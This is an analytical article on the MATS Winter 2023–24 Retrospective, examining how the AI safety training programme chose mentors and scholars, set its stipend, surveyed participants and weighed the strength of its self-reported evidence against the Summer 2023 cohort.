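# The MATS Winter 2023–24 Retrospective: what an AI safety training programme reported about its fifth cohort

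## The programme, its selection process and the 63 scholars

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) is a training programme in Berkeley, California, that pairs people new to AI safety research with senior researchers who mentor them. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MATS began in late 2021 and had supported 155 scholars and 26 mentors by October 2023, when it called for applications to its fifth cohort (MATS, 2023). The 63 scholars in that cohort did their research between January and March 2024.

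In May 2024 Rocket, Vaughan and six colleagues on the MATS team published a long account of the programme's fifth cohort. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* explains how the programme worked, estimates what scholars and mentors got out of it, and lists changes for later cohorts. The authors were evaluating their own programme. MATS wrote and ran the surveys behind most of the figures, and the authors credit no outside evaluator. They also close by asking for donations towards future cohorts. They therefore had reasons to want good results, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

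### What MATS is trying to do

A theory of change explains how a piece of work is supposed to achieve its intended effect. MATS aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI by increasing the number of people who can do good safety research, whether they join existing organisations, found new ones or work independently. In SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for the second cohort, written before the programme shortened its name, the organisers said they believed that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked contacts who could mentor them, peers to discuss research with, financial stability, or an appetite for risk. The programme supplies most of these directly by giving scholars a mentor, a cohort that shares housing and offices, and a stipend.

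The theory also covers the mentors. A senior researcher who wants to take on junior colleagues must normally find money, desks and time for them. MATS takes over the funding, housing, logistics and some of the day-to-day supervision. In return for their time, mentors get help with their research and practice at supervising, which should make them better at running larger teams later.

MATS selects for three qualities in scholars and tries to develop them:

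- Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it.
- Breadth is familiarity with the wider field, including its organisations, their research agendas and useful results from neighbouring subjects.
- Taste is judgement about research direction: which questions to pursue, which assumptions to test, and when to drop a line of work.

### The three phases

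Only Neel Nanda's scholars went through a training phase in the usual sense. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, ran a remote course from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Trainees read papers, watched him do research live and programmed in pairs, then spent the last two weeks on a research sprint with a partner. Nanda admitted 30 people and chose 10 of them to continue to Berkeley, based mainly on the sprint. Another 14 people audited the course, knowing that they could not continue.

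For everyone else, MATS had announced two weeks of training in January, but it replaced this with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy during the main programme. Topics included how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing.

The Research Phase ran for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024, at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley where scholars lived and worked. Scholars met their mentors at least once a week, and most also met regularly with a MATS research manager. Halfway through, each scholar submitted a research plan, and at the end scholars gave ten-minute talks at a two-day symposium. Scholars whom MATS accepted into the Extension Phase, which began in April, continued their projects for about four months with less supervision.

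### Choosing the mentors

MATS picks mentors first and lets them pick scholars. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues give two reasons for this order. The one they think more important is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The other is that funders decide how much to give partly based on who the mentors are, so the mentor list affects how many scholars the programme can afford.

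Would-be mentors fill in a form, and the MATS executive team weighs six questions:

1. How much would a little more work on this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much could the field learn by exploring the agenda, and might it open up a new approach if the field needs one?
4. How much research and mentoring experience does the person have?
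5. What would the person do without MATS's support?
6. How would supporting this person and their scholars shape the ideas and talent of the wider field?

The fifth question counts against people who already have plenty of students or can hire well, since MATS adds less for them. The sixth reflects the programme's size. The authors estimate that the whole field has about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of some 60 scholars could shift it towards the kinds of research the mentors favour. They describe the aim as a diverse portfolio of bets, in which a mentor's value depends on who else is already on the list. They publish no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot tell how they weigh the six questions against each other in practice. For later cohorts, they planned to add an advisory board of senior researchers.

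The mentors' ten agendas included interpretability, which had the largest share and studies what happens inside AI models. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal numbers into algorithms that a person can follow. Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what models can do or tend to do, including dangerous capabilities. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, while control research designs safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. Smaller areas included cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can avoid conflict with one another and with people, and provable AI safety, which seeks mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour.

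The number of mentors is unclear. Rocket and colleagues give 20 in their opening paragraph but 23 in the body, where they name seven returning mentors and sixteen new ones. The programme's own page on the cohort, MATS's *Winter 2024*, gives 20 mentors, 16 of them new, which leaves only four returning mentors instead of seven. Four of the 23 came from one team, New York University's Alignment Research Group, so the figure of 20 may count that team as one mentor, but this is a guess. The figure of 23 is safer because Rocket and colleagues name the mentors it includes.

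Funding then limited how many scholars each mentor could have. The executive team allocated places by judging how much one more scholar would add under each mentor, up to the maximum the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might therefore receive four places before a newcomer received one, but a newcomer's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. Most mentors got fewer places than they had asked for, though 95% of mentors said that another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

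### Admitting the scholars

Of 429 applicants, 63 (15%) reached the Research Phase. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. Applicants applied to one or more mentors, most of whom set demanding questions or tasks. Nanda, for example, asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, working on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and then to show what they had found.

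The authors give two reasons for this difficulty. They believe that a small number of scholars will produce most of the programme's impact, so the process must distinguish well among the very best applicants. They also had too little money and mentor time to accept every good applicant. They quote an earlier MATS document: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who narrowly missed a place as generally quite talented, but they give no data on what those applicants did next, which would be the natural way to test whether the process selected the right people.

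Conflicts of interest also arose. One mentor knew at least one applicant personally and, at MATS's request, followed a formal scoring procedure. The mentor later complained that it took a lot of time for little benefit.

The main change to admissions was a coding test. MATS had concluded after the previous cohort that it should filter applicants better, and screening for software engineering skill took mentors a lot of time. On the advice of Ethan Perez, a mentor in the Summer 2023 cohort, it hired the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants to mentors who do experimental machine learning research. The test measured general programming ability rather than machine learning experience. MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors first had to read every application and decide who should take one. As a result, the test saved mentors much less time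 than intended.

Among accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score of 600, against 15% of applicants. Mentors chose who took the test and could use the results in their decisions, so the gap shows mainly that they valued programming skill, or something that goes with it. It does not show that the test predicts good research. Some applicants with perfect scores were rejected, and two mentors accounted for a disproportionate share of the accepted scholars with lower scores. One of those two rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, but later wrote in a survey that applicants should have had more programming experience. For the next cohort, MATS secured enough tests to screen everyone applying to mentors who need engineers before those mentors read the applications.

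### Who the scholars were

Almost half of the scholars (48%) were still studying for a degree. Counting people by the highest level they had reached or were working towards, 3% had no college education, 38% were at bachelor's level, 30% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. Only 10% already held a PhD, so roughly 18% were doctoral students. MATS had said its ideal applicant would have technical research experience, generally at postgraduate level, but it had encouraged others to apply too. The makeup of the cohort suggests that mentors were willing to accept them. Five scholars took part entirely remotely.

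At the start of the programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it did not exist. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%). Another 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. One scholar would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running in Berkeley at the same time. According to the summary, scholars could give several answers, but the main text quotes an instruction to pick one. If each scholar did pick only one, about 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, and for them the programme changed their working conditions more than their subject. These answers were guesses by newly admitted scholars, and MATS had no way to check them.

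### The stipend

MATS covers housing, office space, travel and computing costs, while a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, pays scholars a stipend. In Summer 2023 the stipend was $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. Excluding the 35% who would have come for nothing, it was $21.79 an hour. MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. Over ten weeks this came to $12,000 per scholar, compared with $16,000 at the old rate.

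Rocket and colleagues estimate that the stipend cut paid for about 18 extra scholars. They do not show the calculation, but counting only stipends gives almost exactly this number. Stipends for the 63 scholars, at $12,000 each, and 24 of Nanda's trainees, at $4,800 each, came to about $871,000. At the old rate, the same sum would have covered those trainees and about 45 scholars. If MATS calculated its estimate this way, the estimate is probably too high, because each extra scholar in Berkeley also needs a room, meals and a desk.

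The authors acknowledge that their evidence for the lower rate is subject to survivorship bias, because a survey of alumni cannot reach anyone whom the old stipend put off. Alumni also know how useful the programme turned out to be, which applicants cannot know. The authors reply that these problems would exist at any level of pay. That is true, but it does not show how many good applicants a cut of a quarter would deter. Their only evidence on this is an anecdote about one person who did not apply because of the stipend. Applications fell by 7% from the previous cohort, which rules out a collapse in interest. This is a rough check, though, because the list of mentors had also changed and the total does not measure the quality of those who stayed away.

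The old rate is also uncertain. A later MATS report on its alumni's careers gives the Summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, but $40 an hour would have been about $6,400. Since $4,800 is the winter rate, the later report most likely assigns the winter figure to the wrong cohort. If the later report is correct, the stipend was not cut between the two cohorts.

### Comparison with Summer 2023

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023) covers the fourth cohort and has much the same structure as the Winter retrospective, so the two can be compared directly.

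| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Entered a training phase | 69 | 30 (Nanda's trainees only) |
| Scholars in the Research Phase | 60 | 63 |
| Share of applicants who reached it | 13% | 15% |
| Mentors | 15, of whom 10 returning | 23, of whom 7 returning |
| Length of the Research Phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Scholars still studying | 30% | 48% |

Both reports give an acceptance rate of about 15%, but the summer rate is the share of applicants who entered training, and nine of those 69 people did not go on to the Research Phase. Applicants were slightly more likely to reach the Research Phase in winter than in summer. The winter programme's two extra weeks of research are also a smaller gain than they appear, because MATS had planned four weeks of online training before the summer programme, and most winter scholars had none.

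The larger change was in the mentors. The number of scholars per mentor fell from 4 to 2.7. Most of the winter mentors were new to the programme, whereas two-thirds of the summer mentors were returning. Any difference in results between the two cohorts could therefore come from the mentors as easily as from the changes MATS made on purpose.

MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 scholars and 7 mentors, and MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 scholars and 17 mentors, but both are short summary pages without admissions figures. No full report on any of the first three cohorts appears to exist, so Summer 2023 is the only baseline for comparison.

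## What scholars and mentors said in surveys

MATS surveyed scholars at the start and end of the Research Phase and also asked mentors for their views. Of the 63 scholars, 56 answered the final survey, though Rocket and colleagues report 61 answers to one question about mentorship. With a response rate of roughly 90%, the results are unlikely to reflect only the most satisfied scholars. A bigger problem is that many questions asked people to estimate how much MATS had helped them, which nobody can observe directly.

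### Ratings of the programme

MATS asked scholars and mentors how likely they were to recommend the programme, on a scale up to 10. It reported the average answer and the net promoter score (NPS), a common measure of customer loyalty. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 6 or below are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to +100.

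If ten people answer, and five are promoters, three are passives and two are detractors, the score is 50 − 20 = +30. Three promoters and seven passives would also give 30 − 0 = +30. Rocks (2016) points out in *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'* that very different sets of answers can produce the same score, so it helps to see the average as well.

Scholars gave MATS an average rating of 9.2 and an NPS of +74, which Rocket and colleagues take as evidence of "a very successful program". The score is very high by commercial standards. Rocks analysed 1,098 sets of ratings for American consumer companies and found an average of +26, with a standard deviation of 24 points. But unlike ordinary customers, scholars received housing and a stipend. *What is Wrong with Net Promoter Score* (2018), which argues against using the score as a stand-alone measure of satisfaction, distinguishes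 the people who use a service from those who decide to buy it. At MATS, scholars used a service that donors paid for, so the score shows that scholars liked what they received but not whether it was worth the donors' money.

Mentors were less enthusiastic, with an average rating of 8.2 and an NPS of +37. Rocket and colleagues do not say how many mentors answered, but it was probably 19. No other group size up to 23 gives an NPS that rounds to +37, and 19 also fits several percentages reported for other mentor questions. If so, the NPS would fall by about five points if one mentor changed a 9 to an 8. One mentor answered 2, which Rocket and colleagues suspect had to do with circumstances unrelated to the programme's quality. Without that answer, the NPS would be about +44 and the average about 8.5.

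Rocks gives a formula for estimating the margin of error. If *p* is the share of promoters, *d* the share of detractors and *n* the number of answers, the variance is *p* + *d* − (*p* − *d*)², and the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(variance / *n*). This gives a margin of at least 26 points either way for 19 mentors and at least 11 for 61 scholars. Rocks also found that the formula gives margins that are too narrow for small groups. Nearly everyone in this cohort answered, so the margins matter mainly for predicting how another cohort would rate the same programme.

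### Mentors, peers and professional contacts

Scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average. Mentors communicated with each scholar for a median of two hours a week and a mean of three. Mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS for 38% of scholars, and half of the others named their peers.

Scholars' experiences of mentorship varied more than the average suggests. One scholar had a mentor who read daily updates, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another, who was mentored remotely, had one 20-to-30-minute meeting a week towards the end and did the project mostly alone.

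MATS asked scholars at the start and end of the programme how many people in AI safety they could comfortably approach for advice, such as a 30-minute conversation about their career, and how many they could approach about working together on a project. Both numbers rose by a median of five. Both include other scholars, so someone could gain five contacts without meeting anyone outside the cohort.

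Rocket and colleagues believe that networking events contributed, because remote scholars reported smaller gains. However, only five people were remote throughout, and remote scholars also lacked the shared housing and offices, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the events from that of living and working together.

### Self-rated skills

Scholars also rated themselves out of 10 on four skills at the start and end. The average rose by 1.93 points for breadth, 1.53 for depth, 1.35 for taste and 1.25 for theory of change, which here means understanding the risks from AI well enough to plan useful work. MATS described several points on each scale. For taste, they were roughly:

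- 1: needs a lot of guidance on research direction;
- 3: is often unsure when to abandon a direction;
- 5: notices when a project is stuck, but may not find a better direction;
- 8: can usually find and pursue good directions independently;
- 10: could lead a research team.

On this scale, the average gain would take a scholar who started at 5 almost halfway to working independently.

Some scholars gave themselves lower scores at the end. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these scholars may have applied the scale differently the second time, because they could not see their first answers, or may have discovered that they had known less than they thought. If many scholars judged themselves more strictly at the end, the averages understate how much they learned. But the averages could also be too high, because people who have just spent ten weeks on a programme expect to have improved.

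The survey had no control group of similar people who did not attend MATS. The scores can therefore show that scholars felt more skilled after ten weeks, but not how much of the change MATS caused. About 37% of scholars had expected to do alignment research that winter anyway, and would presumably have learned something from it. Giving the same two surveys to applicants who narrowly missed a place would have provided a useful comparison. Mentors' ratings can't show MATS's effect either, because mentors assessed these skills only once, halfway through. Self-reports are better evidence about things scholars know first-hand, such as whether they wanted fewer meetings.

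### Research Management

The largest change to staff support was the move from Scholar Support to Research Management. Scholar Support offered optional one-to-one sessions on planning, productivity, careers and communication. Its staff did not usually meet mentors, and scholars with the same mentor might see different staff members, which made shared problems hard to spot.

During the Extension Phase in autumn 2023, MATS's London coordinator tried holding compulsory weekly meetings with each of Ethan Perez's scholars. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing power the scholar needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez, and summarised the answers in a weekly report to him. Perez said these reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins and that he wished they had started sooner. MATS made Research Management its main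 form of support for the winter cohort, and 92% of the scholars who completed the final survey met a research manager at least once.

In the LessWrong comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a MATS staff member argued that the new system worked better because managers approached every scholar instead of waiting for someone to bring them a problem. A reader suggested that scholars gradually take over writing the reports, since communicating well with a mentor is an important research skill. Another staff member agreed that the skill mattered but did not want to take much time from research during the ten weeks, and thought a workshop or the Extension Phase might be a better place for it.

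Scholars might also be less open with a manager who reports to their mentor, even if information is shared only with their consent, as MATS had planned. MATS had earlier observed that scholars sometimes hide problems from mentors, because mentors help decide whether they can continue in the programme. The published comments do not suggest that scholars commonly held back from managers. One scholar said the main benefit was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas, and one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a manager passed on scholars' feedback.

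Scholars rated their likelihood of recommending Research Management at 7.9 out of 10 on average, with an NPS of +23. Mentors averaged 7.7, with an NPS of +7. Other figures suggest only about 15 mentors answered these questions, in which case promoters outnumbered detractors by one person. Even so, every mentor who answered wanted to continue with a research manager, and all but one wanted the same manager.

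MATS also asked people what size of grant they would have valued as much as all their Research Management meetings.

| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Equivalent grants, total | $95,810 | $88,000 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, average | 21 | 8.9 |
| Increase in work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |

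Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors gave higher valuations because they earn more or value their productivity more highly. The two totals add up to about $184,000, though this may count some benefits twice if mentors included help given to their scholars. The retrospective does not report what Research Management cost, so readers cannot tell whether the benefits exceeded it.

The grant figures are probably too high. Scholars who reported extra productive hours valued them at an average of $160 an hour, more than five times their stipend of $30 an hour. Part of the difference may come from benefits other than time, since some people reported no extra hours but still named a grant. People may also name larger sums when no real money is involved.

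The questions about grants and hours came from Lynette Bye, a productivity coach whose own results give some reason for caution. In her *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857 when asked about a grant, but at $774 when asked what they would pay themselves. Fewer clients answered the second question, and a few very large answers raised the first average, so medians are a better guide here. The median grant, calculated from the increase Bye reports, was about $1,000, the same as for MATS scholars.

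Bye also checked clients' estimates of their extra hours by asking for their total productive hours before and after coaching. The average gain was 28 hours a month by this comparison and 25 by direct estimate. The similar results make the estimates look more consistent, but both figures came from the clients, and Bye had no control group either. Rocket and colleagues report only direct estimates.

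MATS asked whether mentors could have replaced the managers. Scholars judged how much of the managers' value their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to spend it. Only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have spent the time and done better than the manager. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. The other 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have, so the main benefit to them may have been more time for other work.

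Rocket and colleagues also argue that managers were useful even when mentors were willing to help. A manager in Berkeley could support scholars whose mentors were elsewhere, and scholars could ask a manager for help without risking looking weak. Mentors who spent less time on each scholar could also take on more scholars if MATS could afford more places in future.

MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers for Summer 2024 and to give weight to research experience, which 40% of mentors with a manager had suggested their manager needed more of. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* later judged research management more helpful in the Extension Phase, when mentors were less involved. The role has since grown. MATS's job description *Research Manager* includes senior managers who lead up to four others, and MATS lists research management among the support for its Winter 2027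 cohort.

### Strategy discussions and smaller services

The weekly strategy discussions got the weakest response. Scholars were expected to attend unless they opted out, and the median scholar went to four of the seven. 51% of respondents wanted fewer discussions, and another 5.7% wanted many fewer. Some found the material too basic or wanted stronger facilitation. One scholar said that the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in, hold more of them early in the programme, and give facilitators better guidance.

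Seminars, which MATS had cut from 23 in the summer to 12, averaged 6.8 out of 10 in optional surveys. The Community Manager's help with personal problems and conflicts benefited a few people a great deal. The median scholar gained no productive hours from it, but the cohort as a whole reported gaining 170.

### What mentors gained

The benefits mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. On average, they estimated that mentoring that winter had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. This figure is hard to interpret, but one mentor expected to take on two or three interns that summer and said that without MATS they might have felt confident enough for only one or two.

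Many fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their specific research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors, who expected more than ten weeks allowed. Help with research is part of what MATS offers mentors in return for their time, and 74% of them said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing. For some mentors, then, the programme may have slowed the research it was meant to assist, at least in the short term. Others got research done that they could not have done alone. One said that a project on interpretability benchmarks would not otherwise have happened.

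### Comparison with Summer 2023

Several questions were similar enough in both cohorts to compare.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9/10, NPS +69 | 9.2/10, NPS +74 |
| Scholars' rating of mentors | 8.0/10 | 8.1/10 |
| Average change in breadth | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| Median change in professional contacts | +4.5 | +5 |
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending staff support | 7.9/10, NPS +28 | 7.9/10, NPS +23 |
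| Median grant equivalent to staff support | $750 | $1,000 |
| Median productive hours gained from staff support | 8 in 8 weeks | 10 in 10 weeks |

Most of the winter figures are slightly better, but the differences are small. The two net promoter scores differ by five points. If about 60 scholars rated the programme each time, then by Rocks's formula the scores would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

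The comparison of breadth is also biased towards the winter cohort. MATS offered summer scholars Alignment 201, a course on AI alignment, before their first self-rating, so their gain excludes anything the course taught them. Winter scholars had their strategy discussions between the two ratings. The larger winter gain is therefore weak evidence that the discussions taught more than the course. The course was not popular, with an NPS of −18.

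Scholars' ratings give little sign that Research Management was better for them than Scholar Support. The average rating was the same, and the median gain was one productive hour a week in both cohorts. However, the summer ratings came only from people who had chosen to use Scholar Support. Research Management reached almost everyone, so keeping the same average could itself be an improvement, and mentors now benefited too.

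Other questions changed too much to compare. Summer scholars estimated what share of the programme's value came from their mentor, and 61% said at least half. Winter scholars instead rated the importance of each part of the programme. The summer survey asked scholars only at the end how much they had improved in depth, taste and theory of change, and their answers averaged 7.2, 6.9 and 5.9 out of 10. The winter survey's two ratings measure change more directly, but its question on depth no longer asked scholars to compare their progress with what they would have learned without MATS.

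## How mentors, graders and a funder judged the scholars

Judgements by other people avoid some of the problems of self-ratings, but most of the people who judged this cohort had ties to MATS. Mentors judged scholars they had picked themselves, alumni marked the scholars' research plans, and the audience that scored the scholars' talks included their friends. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that many scholars applied to for funding, was the most independent of these judges.

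### Mentors' ratings and forecasts

Halfway through the Research Phase, mentors rated scholars on the same four skills that scholars rated in themselves. The average scores out of 10 were 7.4 for depth, 6.9 for breadth, 7.2 for taste and 7.0 for theory of change. On the depth scale, 5 meant average for a researcher in that field and 10 meant world class, so mentors rated the typical scholar's depth well above the average researcher's. This is surprising for a programme aimed at newcomers, though tough admissions or generous marking could partly explain it.

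Rocket and colleagues compared the mentors' ratings with the average of the scores each scholar gave themselves at the start and end of the programme. Mentors tended to rate scholars higher than scholars rated themselves, and the two groups often disagreed about depth and breadth. Either one group judged these skills badly or the two used the scale differently.

The four ratings may also partly measure the same thing. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyses a similar set of four ratings from the next four cohorts. A single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation, so scholars who scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. MATS calls this a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every mark, though scholars who are strong in one quality may also tend to be strong in the others.

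MATS (2026), an overview of the same analysis, found that mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four later cohorts, even though admissions changed. The four winter averages come to about 7.1. The cohorts may have been equally good, or mentors may rate scholars against what they have come to expect from the programme. MATS also found that coding test scores helped predict admission but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because mentors rate only the people they admit, whose test scores probably vary less than those of all applicants.

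Mentors also said what they thought 56 of the 63 scholars could achieve within a year:

- 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference;
- 23 (41%) could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab;
- 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

The question asked what a scholar was likely to be able to do "if they wanted to", so mentors were judging what scholars could do, not what they would do. These judgements are hard to check against later careers, because a scholar who could have founded an organisation might have taken a job instead. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, seven of the ten respondents from this cohort reported having a paper at a top conference, but ten volunteers are too few to show whether the mentors were right.

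Finally, mentors rated how strongly they believed each scholar should get support to continue in AI safety research. The average was 8.1. A 10 meant a very strong belief, and a 5 meant a moderate preference for the scholar to continue. Even the lowest rating, 1, meant only that the mentor would be fine with the scholar stopping, not that the scholar should stop.

### The dispute over generous ratings

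After the previous cohort, readers had already argued about how to interpret such scores. In their summary of Summer 2023, utilistrutil and colleagues reported that for 94% of scholars, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the scholar's continued research at 7 or higher. A commenter called Vaniver objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral, as the net promoter score does, so the figure looked more like a 6% failure rate than a 94% success rate.

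The team replied that mentors had given 18% of projects a 10 and another 28% a 9, for a total of 46%. A second reader thought this was a good result but that the summary still oversold it, because people tend to inflate their scores. A mentor said they had done the opposite, giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and feeling bad about going higher unless the case was very obvious. The discussion also revealed that the published graph had cut off the 10s, and the team corrected it.

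If some mentors inflate their scores and others hold back, no single cut-off identifies strong support. The second reader suggested reporting the average without drawing strong conclusions from it. The winter retrospective reports the average but also says that it demonstrates mentors' enthusiasm. Mentors' endorsements also helped decide who could join the Extension Phase, so mentors who wanted to keep working with a scholar had a reason to score generously.

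### Research plans and talks

In their mid-programme research plans, scholars explained which risk from AI motivated their project, how the research could reduce that risk, and what they would do next. Ten MATS alumni, working as contractors, graded the plans.

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
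| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

Rocket and colleagues conclude that most scholars can formulate and present a research plan effectively, but they do not say what an experienced researcher would have scored, so it is hard to know how good a score of 76 is.

Data from later cohorts give a stronger reason for doubt. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are the programme's abbreviations for research plans) compares plan grades with mentors' ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means that the two measures put people in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Plan grades were also nearly unrelated to whether scholars later published, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08.

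MATS decided that the plans were worth keeping as an exercise but not as a substitute for mentors' judgement. The marking scheme has changed over time, so the winter grades may have been more informative. It matters whether they were, because MATS also used them in some decisions about the Extension Phase.

The talks at the final symposium scored 86 out of 100, which the retrospective calls the median in its summary and the average in the main text. Evaluators gave up to 50 points for what the scholar had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and 15 on average. The audience included other scholars, alumni, MATS staff and local AI safety researchers, which means many evaluators knew the speaker or worked for the programme. These scores are probably the weakest evidence that came from anyone other than the scholars themselves.

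### Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

Forty-two scholars applied to the LTFF for money to continue their projects during the Extension Phase, and it funded 30 of them (71%). Rocket and colleagues describe the 42 as 76% of the cohort, but 42 out of 63 is 67%. The higher percentage fits a group of about 55, so they probably divided by the number of survey respondents. Another five scholars had arrived with grants that they could use for the extension.

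The LTFF's funding decisions are the best evidence in the retrospective that someone outside MATS valued the scholars' work, because the fund had to commit money to it. The decisions were not fully independent of the programme, though. MATS had designed the research plan around the LTFF's application, and many scholars reused parts of their plans when they applied. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, also ran a workshop for scholars on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had. Some applications may have succeeded partly because MATS had prepared the applicants well.

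Rocket and colleagues do not give the LTFF's acceptance rate for similar applicants from outside MATS, which would show whether 71% was unusually high. Even if it was, the scholars might already have been strong enough to win grants when they came to MATS.

MATS's own decisions about the Extension Phase add little further evidence. It based them on mentors' endorsements, plan grades and whether scholars had found outside funding. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants, with two decisions pending. That number is close to the 35 scholars who had grants from the LTFF or from before the programme. The retrospective does not report how far the two groups overlapped, but funding may have decided many of the applications.

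### Remaining career obstacles

At the start and end of the programme, scholars listed the obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Most were less common by the end. Those related to mentorship, collaborators, experience with a particular research agenda, and writing grant proposals fell the most.

At the start, 69% of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, while at the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Rocket and colleagues say grant writing became less of an obstacle because of the updated research plan and related workshops. But confidence rose by almost the same amount in Summer 2023, when 70% began unconfident and 80% finished confident. The summer programme also had a research plan and a workshop on grant applications, so the winter updates probably made little difference to confidence.

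Funding itself became a more common obstacle during the programme and was the second most common by the end. Knowing how to apply for a grant evidently did not reassure scholars that there would be enough money. Rocket and colleagues suggest the increase may be because fewer mentors hired their scholars straight after the programme than in the summer. They also point out that scholars had just been promised a stipend when they first answered, so they may have been thinking less about money. But the same was true in the summer, when funding became a less common obstacle, so the stipend cannot explain the difference between the cohorts.

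At the end, over 60% of scholars still listed their publication record as an obstacle, making it the most common one. The number listing it had fallen during the winter, whereas it rose during the summer. The MATS Winter 2023–24 Retrospective suggests that winter scholars focused more deliberately on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. Since few papers can go from idea to publication in ten weeks, the fall probably reflects papers that scholars expected to publish.

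### Comparison with Summer 2023

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors' average rating for depth | 7.0/10 | 7.4/10 |
| Mentors' average rating for breadth | 6.7/10 | 6.9/10 |
| Mentors' average rating for taste | 7.1/10 | 7.2/10 |
| Mentors' support for continued research | 8.1/10 | 8.1/10 |
| Research plan grade | 74/100 (average) | 76/100 (median) |
| Talk grade | 86/100 | 86/100 |
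| Publication record an obstacle at the end | 75% | over 60% |

Mentors rated the winter scholars slightly higher than the summer scholars on all three skills, but most of the winter mentors were new and may have had different standards. The scales had also changed. For taste, a scholar who could usually find and pursue good directions independently earned a 7 in the summer but an 8 in the winter. If mentors followed the descriptions closely, they judged the winter scholars, who averaged 7.2, to be slightly less independent than the summer scholars, who averaged 7.1.

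The question about support changed too. In the summer, a rating of 5 meant that the mentor was unsure whether the research should continue, but in the winter it meant a moderate preference for the scholar to continue. Mentors' enthusiasm may therefore have differed between the two cohorts, even though the average rating was 8.1 in both.

### The balance of research topics

MATS also concluded that it had supported too much mechanistic interpretability, which featured in 37% of the symposium talks. Interpretability of any kind featured in 52%. Interpretability made up 44% of the scholars' research, compared with 18% for evals and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17% for scalable oversight and control.

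In the summer, only about a fifth of final projects had involved mechanistic interpretability and a third evals or demonstrations. A commenter on the report by utilistrutil and colleagues already worried that MATS was neglecting more speculative work in favour of projects with quick, clear feedback, and suggested cutting both shares by half or more. The team replied that projects that can be tested against reality often have the highest expected value, and that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors it could support. MATS had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor.

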